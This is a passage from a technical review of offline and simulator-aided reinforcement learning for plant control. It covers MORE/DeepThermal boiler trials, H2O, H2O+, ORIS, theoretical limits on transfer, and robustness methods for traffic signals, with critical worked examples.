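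The second test is for density, meaning how common the state and action are in the log. A *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress logged data into a short code and reconstruct them, gives an approximate log density $p$. MORE keeps a step unchanged if $p$ is above a threshold $\ell_p$, again a percentile over the log. For rarer steps, it shrinks the reward:

$$\hat r \leftarrow \frac{\hat r}{1 + \kappa\,(\ell_p - p)}$$

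The constant $\kappa$ was 5 in the benchmarks, so a step with a log density 1 below the threshold, or about 2.7 times rarer than a step at the threshold, keeps a sixth of its reward. The formula only works if rewards are positive, as Zhan and colleagues assume. Dividing a reward of −6 by 6 gives −1, which would make a rare step look better. An engineer whose reward is minus the energy bill would first have to add a constant large enough to make it positive.

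The fan-cooled hall shows why the density test matters. Suppose the logged fan speeds follow a bell curve around 80 per cent, with nine readings in ten between 75 and 85 per cent, and the test treats the other tenth as rare. The reward is the share of full fan power that the controller saves, and the example leaves out the rest of the state.

| Fan speed (%) | Simulated reward | Divided by | Reward used in training |
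|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 76 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 70 | 0.66 | 22 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 244 | 0.004 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 634 | 0.002 |

With the density penalty, the controller settles just above 75 per cent and never reaches the 32 per cent that overheated the hall. The sensitivity test would not have prevented the overheating, because the simulator in that example was a straight line, and noise in the fan speed shifts its predicted temperature by the same amount at 32 per cent as at 80. An ensemble of straight lines fitted to accurate readings would not have helped either, since the lines would agree at every speed. But the density penalty depends on how rare a speed is in the logs, not on whether the simulator is wrong there, so it also rules out 50 per cent, which is safe and would save far more power.

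Neither test addresses hidden confounding, which caused the error in the overheating pump's controller even though both fan speeds were common in the log. Boiler operators may well react to things the sensors don't measure, so the same problem could occur in a power station.

### A price on breaking the limits

MORE then trains on a single batch of logged steps, common simulated steps, and rare simulated steps whose rewards have been reduced. H2O, one of the hybrid methods that Linial and colleagues tested, instead adjusts the value of simulated steps by varying amounts.

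Two critics estimate future reward, and MORE uses the lower estimate to counteract the overestimation that is typical of learning from logs. It has only one critic for the safety cost, since taking the lower of two cost estimates would make dangerous actions look safer. The policy then maximises

$$\min(Q_{r1}, Q_{r2}) - \mu\,(Q_c - \ell)$$

where $Q_{r1}$ and $Q_{r2}$ are the reward estimates, $Q_c$ is the cost estimate and $\mu$ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which works as a price on safety cost. After each update of the policy, MORE adjusts the price with a step size $\eta$:

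$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(Q_c - \ell)\big)$$

Training raises the penalty weight $\mu$ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, so nobody has to work out the right value in advance. If opening a valve further would add 3 to the expected reward and 2 to the expected cost, the net gain is $3 - 2\mu$, and the policy opens the valve further only while $\mu$ is below 1.5.

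In a test on a simulated robot with a limit on the total force in its joints, MORE stayed within the limit at all three settings the researchers tried. Keeping a power station within safe limits is harder. The limit applies to a weighted sum averaged over time, so a policy could break the pressure limit occasionally and make up for it with few temperature violations. The cost estimates also come partly from the simulator, and the density test lowers the rewards of rare steps but leaves their costs unchanged. If the simulator underestimates pressure violations in some rare condition, the cost critic learns the underestimate. The lower reward will usually steer the policy away from such conditions, but the cost estimate doesn't account for the uncertainty. The February 2021 version of the paper lists strict enforcement of constraints among the problems still to solve.

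### Where MORE won and lost

Zhan and colleagues compared MORE with other methods on six standard logs of simulated robots. "Medium" logs come from a single half-trained policy, and "mixed" logs contain everything a policy did while it was learning. The comparison left out MOReL, but its scores can be added from Kidambi and colleagues' own results. Both papers report MOPO's scores, so all the scores can be converted to the usual scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

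| Robot and log | MORE | MOPO | MOReL | Best method without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 50 | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| Hopper, medium | 39 | 28 | 95 | 54 |
| Walker, medium | 79 | 18 | 78 | 81 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 49 | 53 | 40 | 46 |
| Hopper, mixed | 65 | 68 | 94 | 22 |
| Walker, mixed | 42 | 39 | 50 | 25 |

In the researchers' comparison, MORE came first on two of the six logs. Adding MOReL to the comparison leaves it first on one. MORE's main strength was on the medium logs, where the actions vary little and it did much better than MOPO. On the mixed logs, it did almost as well as MOPO or slightly better. It clearly failed on the hopping robot, where MOReL scored far higher on both logs. These scores are less certain than they look, because the paper gives no spread for MORE's results, and the averages are identical in its two versions even though one lists three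 training runs and the other lists five.

In experiments on HalfCheetah, the best thresholds depended on the log. On the mixed log, where the simulator had learned well, lenient settings worked better. The 70th percentile for sensitivity beat the 40th, and it was best to treat only the rarest 10 per cent of steps as rare. On the medium log, the 40th percentile was better for both thresholds. The researchers searched 12 combinations of two sensitivity thresholds, three density thresholds and two rollout lengths. It is easy to test all 12 resulting policies on a benchmark, but nobody can do that on a boiler, and the settings published for the power stations don't include the thresholds.

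### An hour at each load

In the power stations, DeepThermal recommended control settings, and the operators made the changes themselves. A screen in the control room showed the current value of each control above the recommended one, with colours marking large differences.

Zhan and colleagues published results from two of the four stations. At Nanning, in southern China, the trials lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. At Langfang, near Beijing, they ran three more trials in July 2020, one lasting just over two hours.

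| Station | Load (MW) | Largest rise in combustion efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

Other readings also improved. In the 200 MW trial, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. In the 300 MW trial, the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 per cent. All six trials showed a gain, and the advice probably helped.

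These figures probably overstate how much the system helped. Each is the highest efficiency during a trial minus the efficiency at the start, and the highest of many fluctuating readings is usually above the first even if nothing has changed. For example, if efficiency varies randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 12 independent readings in an hour will be 0.33 points above the starting value on average, which is more than the gain in the 290 MW trial. Comparing the average efficiency before and after would remove this bias. The cooler exhaust and cleaner ash make pure chance a less likely explanation, but they may not be separate evidence, since engineers often calculate a boiler's efficiency from the heat lost in the exhaust and the unburned fuel left in the ash.

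The trials also didn't show what would have happened during the same hours without DeepThermal. The coal may have improved during a trial, or the weather may have changed. The operators knew a test was under way and may have paid more attention than usual. A skilled operator adjusting the valves for an hour without advice might also have achieved some of the same gain. Switching the advice on and off on randomly chosen days would separate these effects, but it would take weeks.

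An hour is also too short for slow problems to appear. At Nanning, the oxygen in the exhaust gas fell, which means the boiler burned its coal with less spare air. This reduces heat loss, but too little air can corrode the boiler's walls over months. Each trial was at a single load setting, whereas *A synergetic control framework for pulverizing systems of coal-fired power plants* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes flexibility under changing loads as a central requirement for coal plants now. Operators made every change and could ignore a bad recommendation, so the trials can't show whether the policy would be safe in direct control of the boiler.

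### Retraining, and the record since

Zhan and colleagues planned to collect new records every few months and retrain the policy on them to keep up with wear and fouling in the boilers.

Retraining would have a second benefit. Once operators follow the recommendations, the log will include conditions that used to exist only in the simulator. If the simulator was wrong about them, the new records will show the error. But if operators follow the advice closely and the researchers keep dropping old data, the log will narrow again to the conditions the new policy produces. And if operators reject the advice mainly when they notice something the sensors miss, the new log will contain hidden confounding too. The paper gives no results from before and after a retraining.

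JD claimed a larger gain than the paper reported. In December 2020, Hu reported in *JD builds AI control system that can save China's thermal power plants* the company's figures from a test that March, in which boilers with the system were 93.9 per cent efficient and boilers without it were 92.75 per cent efficient. The difference of 1.15 points is nearly twice the largest gain in the paper, though it may partly reflect differences between the boilers. Hu also wrote that the system adjusts boilers automatically, whereas operators made the adjustments in the published trials. The same month, Yang (2020) announced on JD's website, in *JD iCity to Digitalize One More Thermal Power Plant with AI*, that the company had won a contract for the Langfang plant, five months after the trials there.

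JD and the researchers appear to have published no later measurements, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted or whether the four stations still use the system. Other engineers have since given reinforcement learning direct control of a smaller part of a coal plant. *基于深度强化学习的火电机组制粉系统自启停智能决策* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides when to start and stop coal mills on a 1,000 MW unit. The team checked the system in simulation before using it on the plant. Zhan and colleagues later worked on data centres, where they cited the lack of reliable simulators as one of the main obstacles and trained their controller without one.

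## How do other methods decide which simulated data to trust, and can the logs do harm?

DeepThermal's simulator was built from the operators' records, so its filters could only measure how rare a simulated step was in those records and how much noise changed the prediction. If an engineer has a separate physics-based simulator, they can also compare its predictions with the log to estimate where the simulator is wrong. Several methods do this and give simulated data less weight where the estimated error is large. They still rely on the log, which contains evidence of how the plant responds but also examples of how operators used to run it, and those examples can limit how well a new controller performs.

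### Telling real steps from simulated ones

Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, introduced H2O, one of the hybrid methods in the B4MRL benchmark. It trains a policy on a fixed log and on new simulated rollouts at the same time. To decide how far to trust a simulated step, H2O estimates the ratio $\hat P(s'|s,a)/P(s'|s,a)$, where $\hat P$ and $P$ are the simulator's and the plant's probabilities of moving to the next state $s'$. Nobody knows $P$, so H2O trains two classifiers, networks that estimate the probability that a step is real and not simulated. One receives only the state and action, and the other also receives the next state. By Bayes' rule,

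$$\frac{\hat P(s'|s,a)}{P(s'|s,a)} = \frac{1-p(\text{real}|s,a,s')}{p(\text{real}|s,a,s')}\bigg/\frac{1-p(\text{real}|s,a)}{p(\text{real}|s,a)}$$

Suppose half of all steps with fans at 80 per cent are real, but only a fifth of those that end with the aisle at 26 °C are. The ratio is (0.8/0.2)/(0.5/0.5) = 4, so the simulator predicts 26 °C four times as often as it happens. H2O divides by the odds for the state and action alone, so it doesn't penalize a fan speed just because the new policy chooses it more often than the old one did. For example, if nine in ten steps with fans at 76 per cent are simulated, and the next state doesn't change those odds, the ratio is 9/9 = 1.

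The comparison needs real steps taken under the same conditions as the simulated ones. If the real fans never ran at 50 per cent, both classifiers will label every step at that speed as simulated, whether or not the simulated temperature is right.

The gap $u(s,a)$ is the average logarithm of this ratio over the next states the simulator could produce. H2O approximates it with ten random points around the single next state the simulator returned. These points are spread as widely as the states in the whole log, which could hide small errors. In a hall whose aisle temperature varies by about a degree over the year, an error of 0.05 °C might go undetected.

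### Lowering some values and raising others

H2O then fits the value function $Q$ by minimising

$$\beta\Big(\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\delta^2\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{B}\left[\frac{P(s'|s,a)}{\hat P(s'|s,a)}\,\delta^2\right]$$

$D$ is the log and $B$ is the store of simulated steps. $\delta$ is the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and its usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. $\omega(s,a)$ is the gap $u(s,a)$ divided by its sum over all states and actions.

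The logarithm is a soft maximum, and minimising it lowers values where the simulator looks wrong. A state and action with twice the gap gets twice the downward push, and one whose value is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the push. The next term raises the values of states and actions in the logged data. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of both terms. Because $\omega$ is a share of the total, it would stay the same if every gap were ten times smaller. Someone therefore has to choose $\beta$ to suit the simulator. Niu and colleagues used 0.01 in their simulated tests, and 0.1 and 1 in two tasks on a real robot.

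The last two terms are the training errors on real and simulated steps. Each simulated step has a weight proportional to how likely its next state is on the real plant. In the example, a step that ends at 26 °C has a weight of a quarter.

When a deterministic simulator predicts the wrong next state, this weighting can reduce the error's influence but cannot supply the right state. If all the data for an action is simulated, the value that minimises the error on those steps is the same whether their weight is 1 or 0.01. With the lower weight, a neural network may rely more on data from actions it treats as similar, which helps only if they are similar.

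Niu and colleagues also analysed a simplified version, which replaces the soft maximum with an ordinary average. For a finite table of states and actions, each update subtracts the following amount from the usual target:

$$\beta\,\frac{\omega(s,a)-d_D(s,a)}{d_D(s,a)+d_B(s,a)}$$

Here $d_D$ and $d_B$ are the shares of the logged and simulated steps that have this state and action. If an action makes up 5 per cent of both, and 1 per cent of the total gap, the fraction is (0.01 − 0.05)/0.10 = −0.4, so the action gets a bonus of $0.4\beta$. An action with the same gap and the same share of simulated steps, but absent from the log, gets a penalty of $0.2\beta$. Niu and colleagues argue that the bonus encourages useful exploration where real data are plentiful. On a plant, the bonus would also reward the settings that the old controller used most.

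### How well H2O works, and what H2O+ changed

The main tests used HalfCheetah, the simulated runner from the earlier benchmarks, with the unaltered version standing in for the real system. With logs from a half-trained policy and doubled gravity in the simulator, H2O averaged a return of 7,085. Training in the faulty simulator alone gave 4,513, and CQL, a standard method that uses only the log, gave 6,066. H2O had the highest return in six of nine combinations of log and fault. In the other three, an earlier method that uses classifiers to adjust simulated rewards did better, by about 1 per cent or less in two of them.

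Niu and colleagues then tested H2O with parts of it removed. On a log of mixed quality with doubled gravity, replacing $\omega$ with a uniform value reduced the return from 6,813 to 6,675, a smaller change than the variation between training runs. Without the weights on simulated errors, the return fell to 4,721, below the 5,774 that CQL reached with no simulator. The weights therefore mattered much more than estimating where to lower the values, which added little.

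These tests suited the classifiers because the log contained evidence of the fault. Doubled gravity affects every step, including those near the logged conditions. In the fan-cooled hall, the simulator was wrong only outside the logged range, so the log contained no such evidence.

Niu and colleagues also tested H2O on a real robot that balances on two wheels, using a log of 100,000 steps recorded under human control. The H2O policy kept the robot upright and steady. The CQL policy made it hit the ground within 12 seconds, and with the policies trained in the simulator it fell almost at once.

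Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *H2O+*, removed the explicit gap estimate and the terms that lower and raise values. They kept the classifier-based weights and changed the target. H2O+ learns a separate function $V(s)$ from real data alone and mixes it in:

$$r + \gamma\big[\lambda V(s') + (1-\lambda)\,Q(s',a')\big]$$

The full version adds an exploration bonus to the $Q$ term. $V$ keeps the estimates from drifting too far when simulated steps are misleading. Its influence is mild at $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting in all the experiments.

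H2O+ beat H2O on average in all three groups of tests. On a walking robot, H2O's average return across seven simulator faults was 2,738, below the 3,390 achieved by a method that used only the log. H2O+ averaged 3,596, 6 per cent more than the log-only method. The weights again mattered more than the new component. In one setting, removing the weights reduced the return from 6,861 to 5,579, while setting $\lambda$ to zero reduced it only to 6,738, a difference within the variation between runs.

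The H2O+ robot test used only 16,588 logged steps, about 90 seconds of driving. H2O+ balanced the robot for over 30 seconds, while the original H2O fell in under three. The earlier success had needed six times as much data, about 100,000 steps. At one reading every five minutes, a plant would take 58 days to record 16,588 steps and almost a year to record 100,000.

### Starting from familiar states

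Hou, Sun and colleagues (2024) present a method called ORIS in *Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators*. They train a *generative adversarial network*, which is a pair of networks, on the log. The generator produces plant states and the discriminator learns to tell them from logged ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. After training, the generator supplies starting states for simulated rollouts. The policy takes some actions at random during these rollouts, so the data also cover actions it would not otherwise choose.

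The discriminator's output $D(s)$ then sets the weight of each simulated step:

$$w(s) = \text{clip}\big(1-2D(s),\ w_{min},\ w_{max}\big)$$

The clip function keeps the weight between a small minimum and a maximum. For a state like those in the log, $D(s)$ is close to 0.5 because the generator's imitations are hard to distinguish from real states, so the weight is close to the minimum. For an unfamiliar state, $D(s)$ is close to zero and the weight is high. ORIS therefore relies on the simulator most where the log has no data, whereas MORE relies on it least there. Hou and colleagues reason that simulated steps would conflict with real ones in familiar states, but that unfamiliar states have no real steps to conflict with.

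But the simulator can be wrong even when there is no conflict. In the fan-cooled hall, the logged aisle temperatures are between 25 and 26 °C. A simulated aisle at 30 °C would look unfamiliar and get a high weight, although the real aisle would reach 36.75 °C at that fan speed. ORIS has no test that would detect this error.

It did well on standard robot benchmarks. The table gives average scores over 12 logs, on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The best method that used only the logs averaged 66.8.

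| Fault in the simulator | Simulator alone | H2O | ORIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | 27.8 | 33.6 | 74.5 |
| Weak friction | 58.2 | 35.5 | 77.6 |
| Noisy actions | 32.8 | 38.5 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain came from the starting states. On one log for a hopping robot, using the ordinary starting position instead cut the score by 47 per cent, while replacing the discriminator's weights with H2O's cut it by 9 per cent. From the ordinary position, the robot falls within a few steps and rarely reaches a state worth learning from. Good starting states also made up for a lack of data. ORIS lost only 8 per cent of its score when it had 5 per cent of that log.

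Hou and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to pick up a block and place it at a target. They used an off-the-shelf simulator without adapting its robot model. ORIS placed the block in 98.7 per cent of attempts. A policy trained only in the simulator succeeded in 27.6 per cent, the best policy trained only on the log succeeded in 4 per cent, and H2O never picked the block up.

Generated starting states may help less in a plant, because a simulator often needs starting values that the sensors don't record. Sbsim's grid, for example, includes boxes of wall as well as air, and each box needs a starting temperature.

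### Newer methods, and a more cautious use of the simulator

*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides current methods into those that adjust the rewards of simulated steps, those that filter the steps and those that generate new ones. It proposes a filter that sorts the data into clusters and trains a separate classifier for each, which should help when a simulator is wrong only in some situations. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) filters steps by their value as well as their realism. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates data instead, because a filter can only choose among existing steps.

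Researchers still usually test these methods on robots. *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulated robots with stiff joints, altered bodies or changed friction, and allows 5,000 steps of data from the target system, which a plant would record in 17 days.

Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use the simulator only to reduce random error, so that its own errors do not shift the answer. Suppose a controller has run for 20 days at an average cost of $40. The simulator gives $46 for the same 20 days and $44 for a whole year of weather. The 20 days were therefore about $2 dearer than usual, and the corrected estimate for the year is $38. The simulator overstated the cost by $6, but this doesn't matter, because only the difference between its two figures enters the estimate.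 In general, with a constant $\lambda$ that is 1 in this example, the estimate is

$$\bar x_{real} - \lambda\,\big(\bar x_{sim,\,same} - \bar x_{sim,\,many}\big)$$

Hemo and colleagues apply this formula to the training errors of the value function. In the basic version, with unlimited simulated data and the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated quantities. A correlation of 0.9 therefore removes 81 per cent of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 removes 25 per cent. For the value function, this reduces only the random error that comes from which states and actions the data happen to contain. The simulator cannot reduce the randomness in how the real system responds.

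The method also avoids a weakness in weights like H2O's. If the simulator and the plant are both deterministic and disagree at all, the ratio of their probabilities is either zero or infinite, so H2O limits its classifiers' outputs to keep the ratio between about 1/55 and 55. Hemo and colleagues weight simulated steps only by how common their state and action are, and ignore steps where this weight is too large.

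In a test on a simulated humanoid, simply mixing real and simulated data gave the most accurate estimate of a policy's value when real data were scarcest. With more than about 2,000 real samples, the new method was more accurate. When used to train policies for other robots, the new method matched the other methods when the simulator was nearly right, and matched or beat them when the simulator was badly wrong.

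This way of avoiding bias has limitations. The real data still determine what the method learns, so it can make better use of a log but can't show what would happen at a fan speed the log doesn't contain. The method also requires resetting the simulator to logged states, and its offline version assumes that the same known policy produced both sets of data.

### How much real data can a simulator save?

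The general theoretical result is discouraging. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2024, published at the AISTATS conference in 2025) considers a learner that has a fixed dataset from a source system, such as an imperfect simulator, and can also experiment live on the target system. Both systems have $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, with the same rewards and starting conditions, and differ only in their transition probabilities. The learner aims to find a policy whose expected total reward in the target is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, using as few target samples as possible.

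Learning a nearly optimal policy without the source data takes on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Qu and colleagues prove that if the learner does not know how the two systems differ, source data cannot improve on this order in the worst case, even if the systems are similar. The difficult cases are those where the systems differ just enough to change the best policy, because detecting such a small difference takes as much real data as learning from scratch. A simulator can still provide a good first policy, as the simulation lemma implies, but it can't guarantee that learning a nearly optimal one will take less real data.

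The saving becomes possible if the learner knows a number $\beta$ such that, for every state and action, the two systems either behave identically or differ by at least $\beta$. (This is unrelated to H2O's $\beta$. The difference here is half the summed difference in next-state probabilities.) Some policy must also be able to reach each state and action with probability at least $\sigma$ at some step, and the source data must be plentiful everywhere. The algorithm first experiments on the target to find the set $\mathcal B$ of states and actions where the systems differ. It then collects further data only for those and relies on the source for the rest. Let $N_0$ be the $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples that learning from scratch takes. Apart from constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

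$$N_0\,\frac{|\mathcal B|}{SA} + A\left(\frac{HS}{\sigma\beta}\right)^2$$

target samples, or $N_0$ if that is smaller. The first term is the cost of learning how the target behaves where the systems differ, and the second is the cost of finding those places.

With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, learning from scratch takes 80 billion samples on this scale. If the systems differ in 5 per cent of cases and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the total falls to 4.6 billion. If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, finding the differences alone would take 400 billion, so the algorithm ignores the source data and learns from scratch. The absolute figures mean little, but the comparison shows how much the saving depends on the differences being few, large and easy to reach.

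Qu and colleagues confirmed the saving on a grid with 16 positions. The algorithm found the best policy with about a million target samples, while a leading method that used no source data learned more slowly. Setting the algorithm's $\beta$ too high did little harm.

Plant simulators rarely meet these conditions. A simulated building is usually slightly wrong almost everywhere, so $\mathcal B$ would include nearly every state and action. The search for differences would also have to visit all of them, including the dangerous ones. The result does not rule out a saving for a particular plant, where the simulator's errors may be less harmful than the worst case, but no method can guarantee one without some knowledge of those errors.

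Qu and colleagues list old operating records as a possible source of shifted data. A log from before a chiller was cleaned doesn't reflect how the chiller runs now, so engineers may need to check the log as carefully as they would a simulator.

### When adding logs makes the policy worse

Even a log from the right system can do harm. Hou and colleagues included logs of random behaviour in their tests, and in six of the nine cases with these logs, ORIS did worse than training in the faulty simulator alone. The largest loss was on the walking robot with weak friction, where the score fell from 76.1 to 22.5. They suggest that ORIS relied on a misleading log. Linial and colleagues saw a similar effect with random logs and noisy simulator readings, and both of their hybrid methods did worse than training in the simulator alone.

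A plant's log can be full of poor decisions, even though nobody would run a power station at random. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* measured the effect of such a log in sbsim, the office-building simulator. The researchers trained SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of them. The usual setup fills the buffer in advance with 1,440 steps, or five days, of the building's fixed schedule, which heats the water to 77 °C from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. and to 42 °C at other times.

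| Controller | Simulated cost per day |
|---|---|
| The building's schedule | $41.27 |
| SAC, starting with the schedule's steps | $37.18 |
| SAC, starting with an empty buffer | $35.57 |
| Lowest permitted settings all day | $35.51 |

The last row shows the minimum cost, which the researchers measured by holding the water at 37 °C and the supply air at 12 °C. Almost all of that cost is electricity for equipment that the controller can't switch off. All four controllers kept the simulated rooms within their comfort limits.

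Starting with the schedule's steps accounts for $1.61 of the $1.67 difference between the usual SAC controller and the floor. The researchers also tried seven variants that started with those steps but used different reward weights, extra inputs or a longer planning horizon, and these cost between $37.35 and $37.42. The researchers report no repeated runs, but chance is an unlikely explanation because all eight controllers that started with the schedule's steps cost more than $37, while two that started empty cost less than $36.

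The researchers think that the value function learned first from steps with very hot water, and that its estimates stayed biased towards high temperatures. SAC also rewards variety in its actions, which works against a policy that must choose the lowest setting every time. This probably explains the last six cents between the empty-buffer controller and the floor. The explanation for the bias is plausible but incomplete, because the schedule's steps include the high cost of hot water, and the controller should in principle learn from them to avoid it. The study compares costs but doesn't examine the learned values, so it can't show why the effect lasted.

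The researchers name three conditions that seem necessary for this much harm. The schedule was far from the best policy, about 16 per cent above the floor. The best action was at the edge of the permitted range, where SAC has trouble staying. The weather was mild, so the comfort limits did not force the controller to use more heat. In a cold winter, the boiler would have to run, and the best settings would probably be closer to the schedule's. Records of good decisions can speed up learning, and the researchers do not advise against using them in general.

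All of these costs were simulated for a single day in July, so the study can't show that the cheaper policy would suit the real building. The calibration that Goldfeder and colleagues describe never compared sbsim's energy figures with the building's meters, and it left the simulator too warm in large parts of the interior. Real rooms there might be too cold with water at 37 °C, a temperature the schedule never used.

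The study also doesn't report whether the 1,440 steps were recorded in the real building. If the schedule ran in the simulator, those steps could pass on the schedule's behavior but contained no information about the real building. The experiment would then have measured the harm a log can do, but not the benefit of real data. Real records might have corrected the simulator at 42 and 77 °C, but not at 37 °C.

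A log ties a policy to the real plant and also to the way people used to run it, but a training method can partly separate the two. H2O uses the log to assess the simulator when setting its weights, while its bonus for logged actions favours old habits. In the test with doubled gravity, removing the terms that lower and raise values reduced H2O's return by only 5 per cent, and H2O+ did better without them. On a plant, though, a pull towards familiar settings may be all that stops a policy from exploiting errors the log cannot reveal. In the fan-cooled hall, that pull would have to be weak to rule out running wastefully at 80 per cent, but strong to prevent overheating at 32 per cent.

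## Does training for robustness protect against simulator mismatch?

Training for robustness protects a policy against some simulator errors, mainly those its designers expected, but it can make the policy worse if the simulator was already good enough. It aims for a policy that performs acceptably whatever the error is. Engineers can instead estimate the error and correct for it. Correction did better in most tests on traffic signals, but controllers trained for robustness have run a real tokamak.

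### Training for the average plant, or for the worst

*Domain randomization* means varying a simulator's parameters during training so that the policy works across the whole range. Each episode draws new parameters $\xi$ from a distribution $p$, and training maximises the average value:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's value in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. The method needs no trials on the real system. In *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control*, Turnau, Da and colleagues (2025) consider it most useful when the real system is uncertain or changing.

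*Robust optimisation* replaces the average with the worst case in a set of simulators $\Xi$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ J_\xi(\pi)$$

If the real plant behaves like some member of the set, the policy will do at least as well there as its worst simulated score, but it may be more cautious than the plant requires. Suppose the engineer of the fan-cooled hall knows that the aisle settles at $18 + b/u$ degrees at fan speed $u$, but knows only that $b$ is between 5 and 7. If breaking the 30 °C limit counts as a very large loss, the max-min controller has to be safe at $b = 7$, so it runs the fans at 58 per cent of full speed. The true $b$ is 6, so 50 per cent would be enough, and the controller uses 59 per cent more fan power than necessary. A controller that only kept the average temperature across the range at 30 °C would run the fans at 50 per cent, and the hall would reach 32 °C if $b$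 were 7.

Both methods can fail if the range leaves out the true value. Suppose the engineer varies the slope of the straight-line simulator, whose controller overheated the hall, by 20 per cent either way. The max-min controller now stops at 40 per cent speed instead of 32, but the real hall still reaches 33 °C. To be safe, the engineer would have to include a slope 60 per cent steeper than the fitted one, and would find no reason in the log to do so.

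A controller can be less cautious if it can tell from its readings which plant it is running. For example, a controller that measures the aisle temperature can slow the fans until the aisle nears its limit, whatever the value of $b$. Training across many values of $b$ can produce this behaviour, so a policy trained this way may learn to estimate $b$ to some extent.

### Changing the action so that the simulator lands in the right place

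*Grounded action transformation* came to traffic signals from robotics. It leaves the simulator's equations alone and changes the actions that go into it, using two models. The *forward model* $f$ learns from real data to predict the next real state. The *inverse model* $h$ learns from simulated data which action takes the simulator from one given state to another. When the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the simulator receives this action instead:

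$$\hat a = h\big(s,\ f(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the real room from the calibration section follows $s' = 0.9s + 0.2a$ and the simulator follows $s' = s + 0.4a$, where $s$ is how far the room is above its setpoint. The room is 1 °C too warm and the policy chooses $a = -2$. The forward model predicts that the real room would end up 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 °C above its setpoint. The inverse model outputs −1.25, the action that brings the simulator to 0.5 °C, and the simulator executes it in place of −2. The policy then learns that its −2 led to 0.5 °C, as it would in the real room. Without the correction, it would have learned that −2 leads to 0.2 °C.

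The correction depends on the forward model. If the old controller always chose $a = -0.5s$, both sets of constants fit its log perfectly, so a forward model learned from that log could leave the error uncorrected. The simulator must also have an action that reaches the predicted state, which is harder to guarantee when the only actions are a few signal phases (combinations of green lights).

*Uncertainty-aware Grounded Action Transformation towards Sim-to-Real Transfer for Traffic Signal Control* (Da, Mei and colleagues, 2023) adds a check called UGAT. The transformation also estimates its own uncertainty, and if the estimate is at or above the recent average, the simulator executes the policy's original action. Like DeepThermal's filters, the check limits the influence of uncertain predictions, but it does so by using the simulator without correction. Turnau and colleagues extended the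 method to groups of junctions by giving each junction's forward model the states and actions of its neighbours.

Delayed actions need a different correction. Suppose a signal controller decides every 10 seconds, but each change takes effect 20 seconds after the request. A controller that looks only at the present queue will keep asking for green until the first green arrives. The extra greens then follow after the queue has gone, while cars wait on the other road. A better controller predicts the state in which its new action will take effect, by running a model through the two actions already on their way:

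$$\hat s_{t+2} = f\big(f(s_t,\,a_{t-2}),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

It then chooses $a_t$ for $\hat s_{t+2}$ instead of $s_t$. The Delayed-Q method works this way, and another method, PRLight, predicts the later traffic in a single step.

### Ten road networks and 33 kinds of trouble

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, tested 18 remedies for mismatch in traffic-signal control. They trained policies in a traffic simulator called CityFlow and used a second one, SUMO, as the real world. Their ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place supplied one single junction and one group of 3 to 16 junctions. The researchers first adjusted the simulated vehicles until a policy's average travel time in the two simulators agreed to within 0.3 to 19 seconds. They then introduced one mismatch at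 a time:

- Sixteen observation settings add noise to the vehicle counts, make detectors read zero, limit detectors to the last 10 to 100 metres of road, or combine these faults.
- Nine action settings delay each signal change by 20 to 60 seconds, or apply the timing and sequence rules of real American signals.
- Four transition settings imitate light and heavy vehicle loads, rain and snow. In snow, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6.
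- Four reward settings score the policy on a hidden objective that favours efficiency, emissions, fairness or safety.

The researchers applied the remedies to two base controllers, DQN and PressLight. DQN is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and PressLight adds ideas from traffic theory about balancing queues. Each remedy could use up to 300 simulated hours of traffic, at most 100 of them in SUMO. The full benchmark took 3,760 runs.

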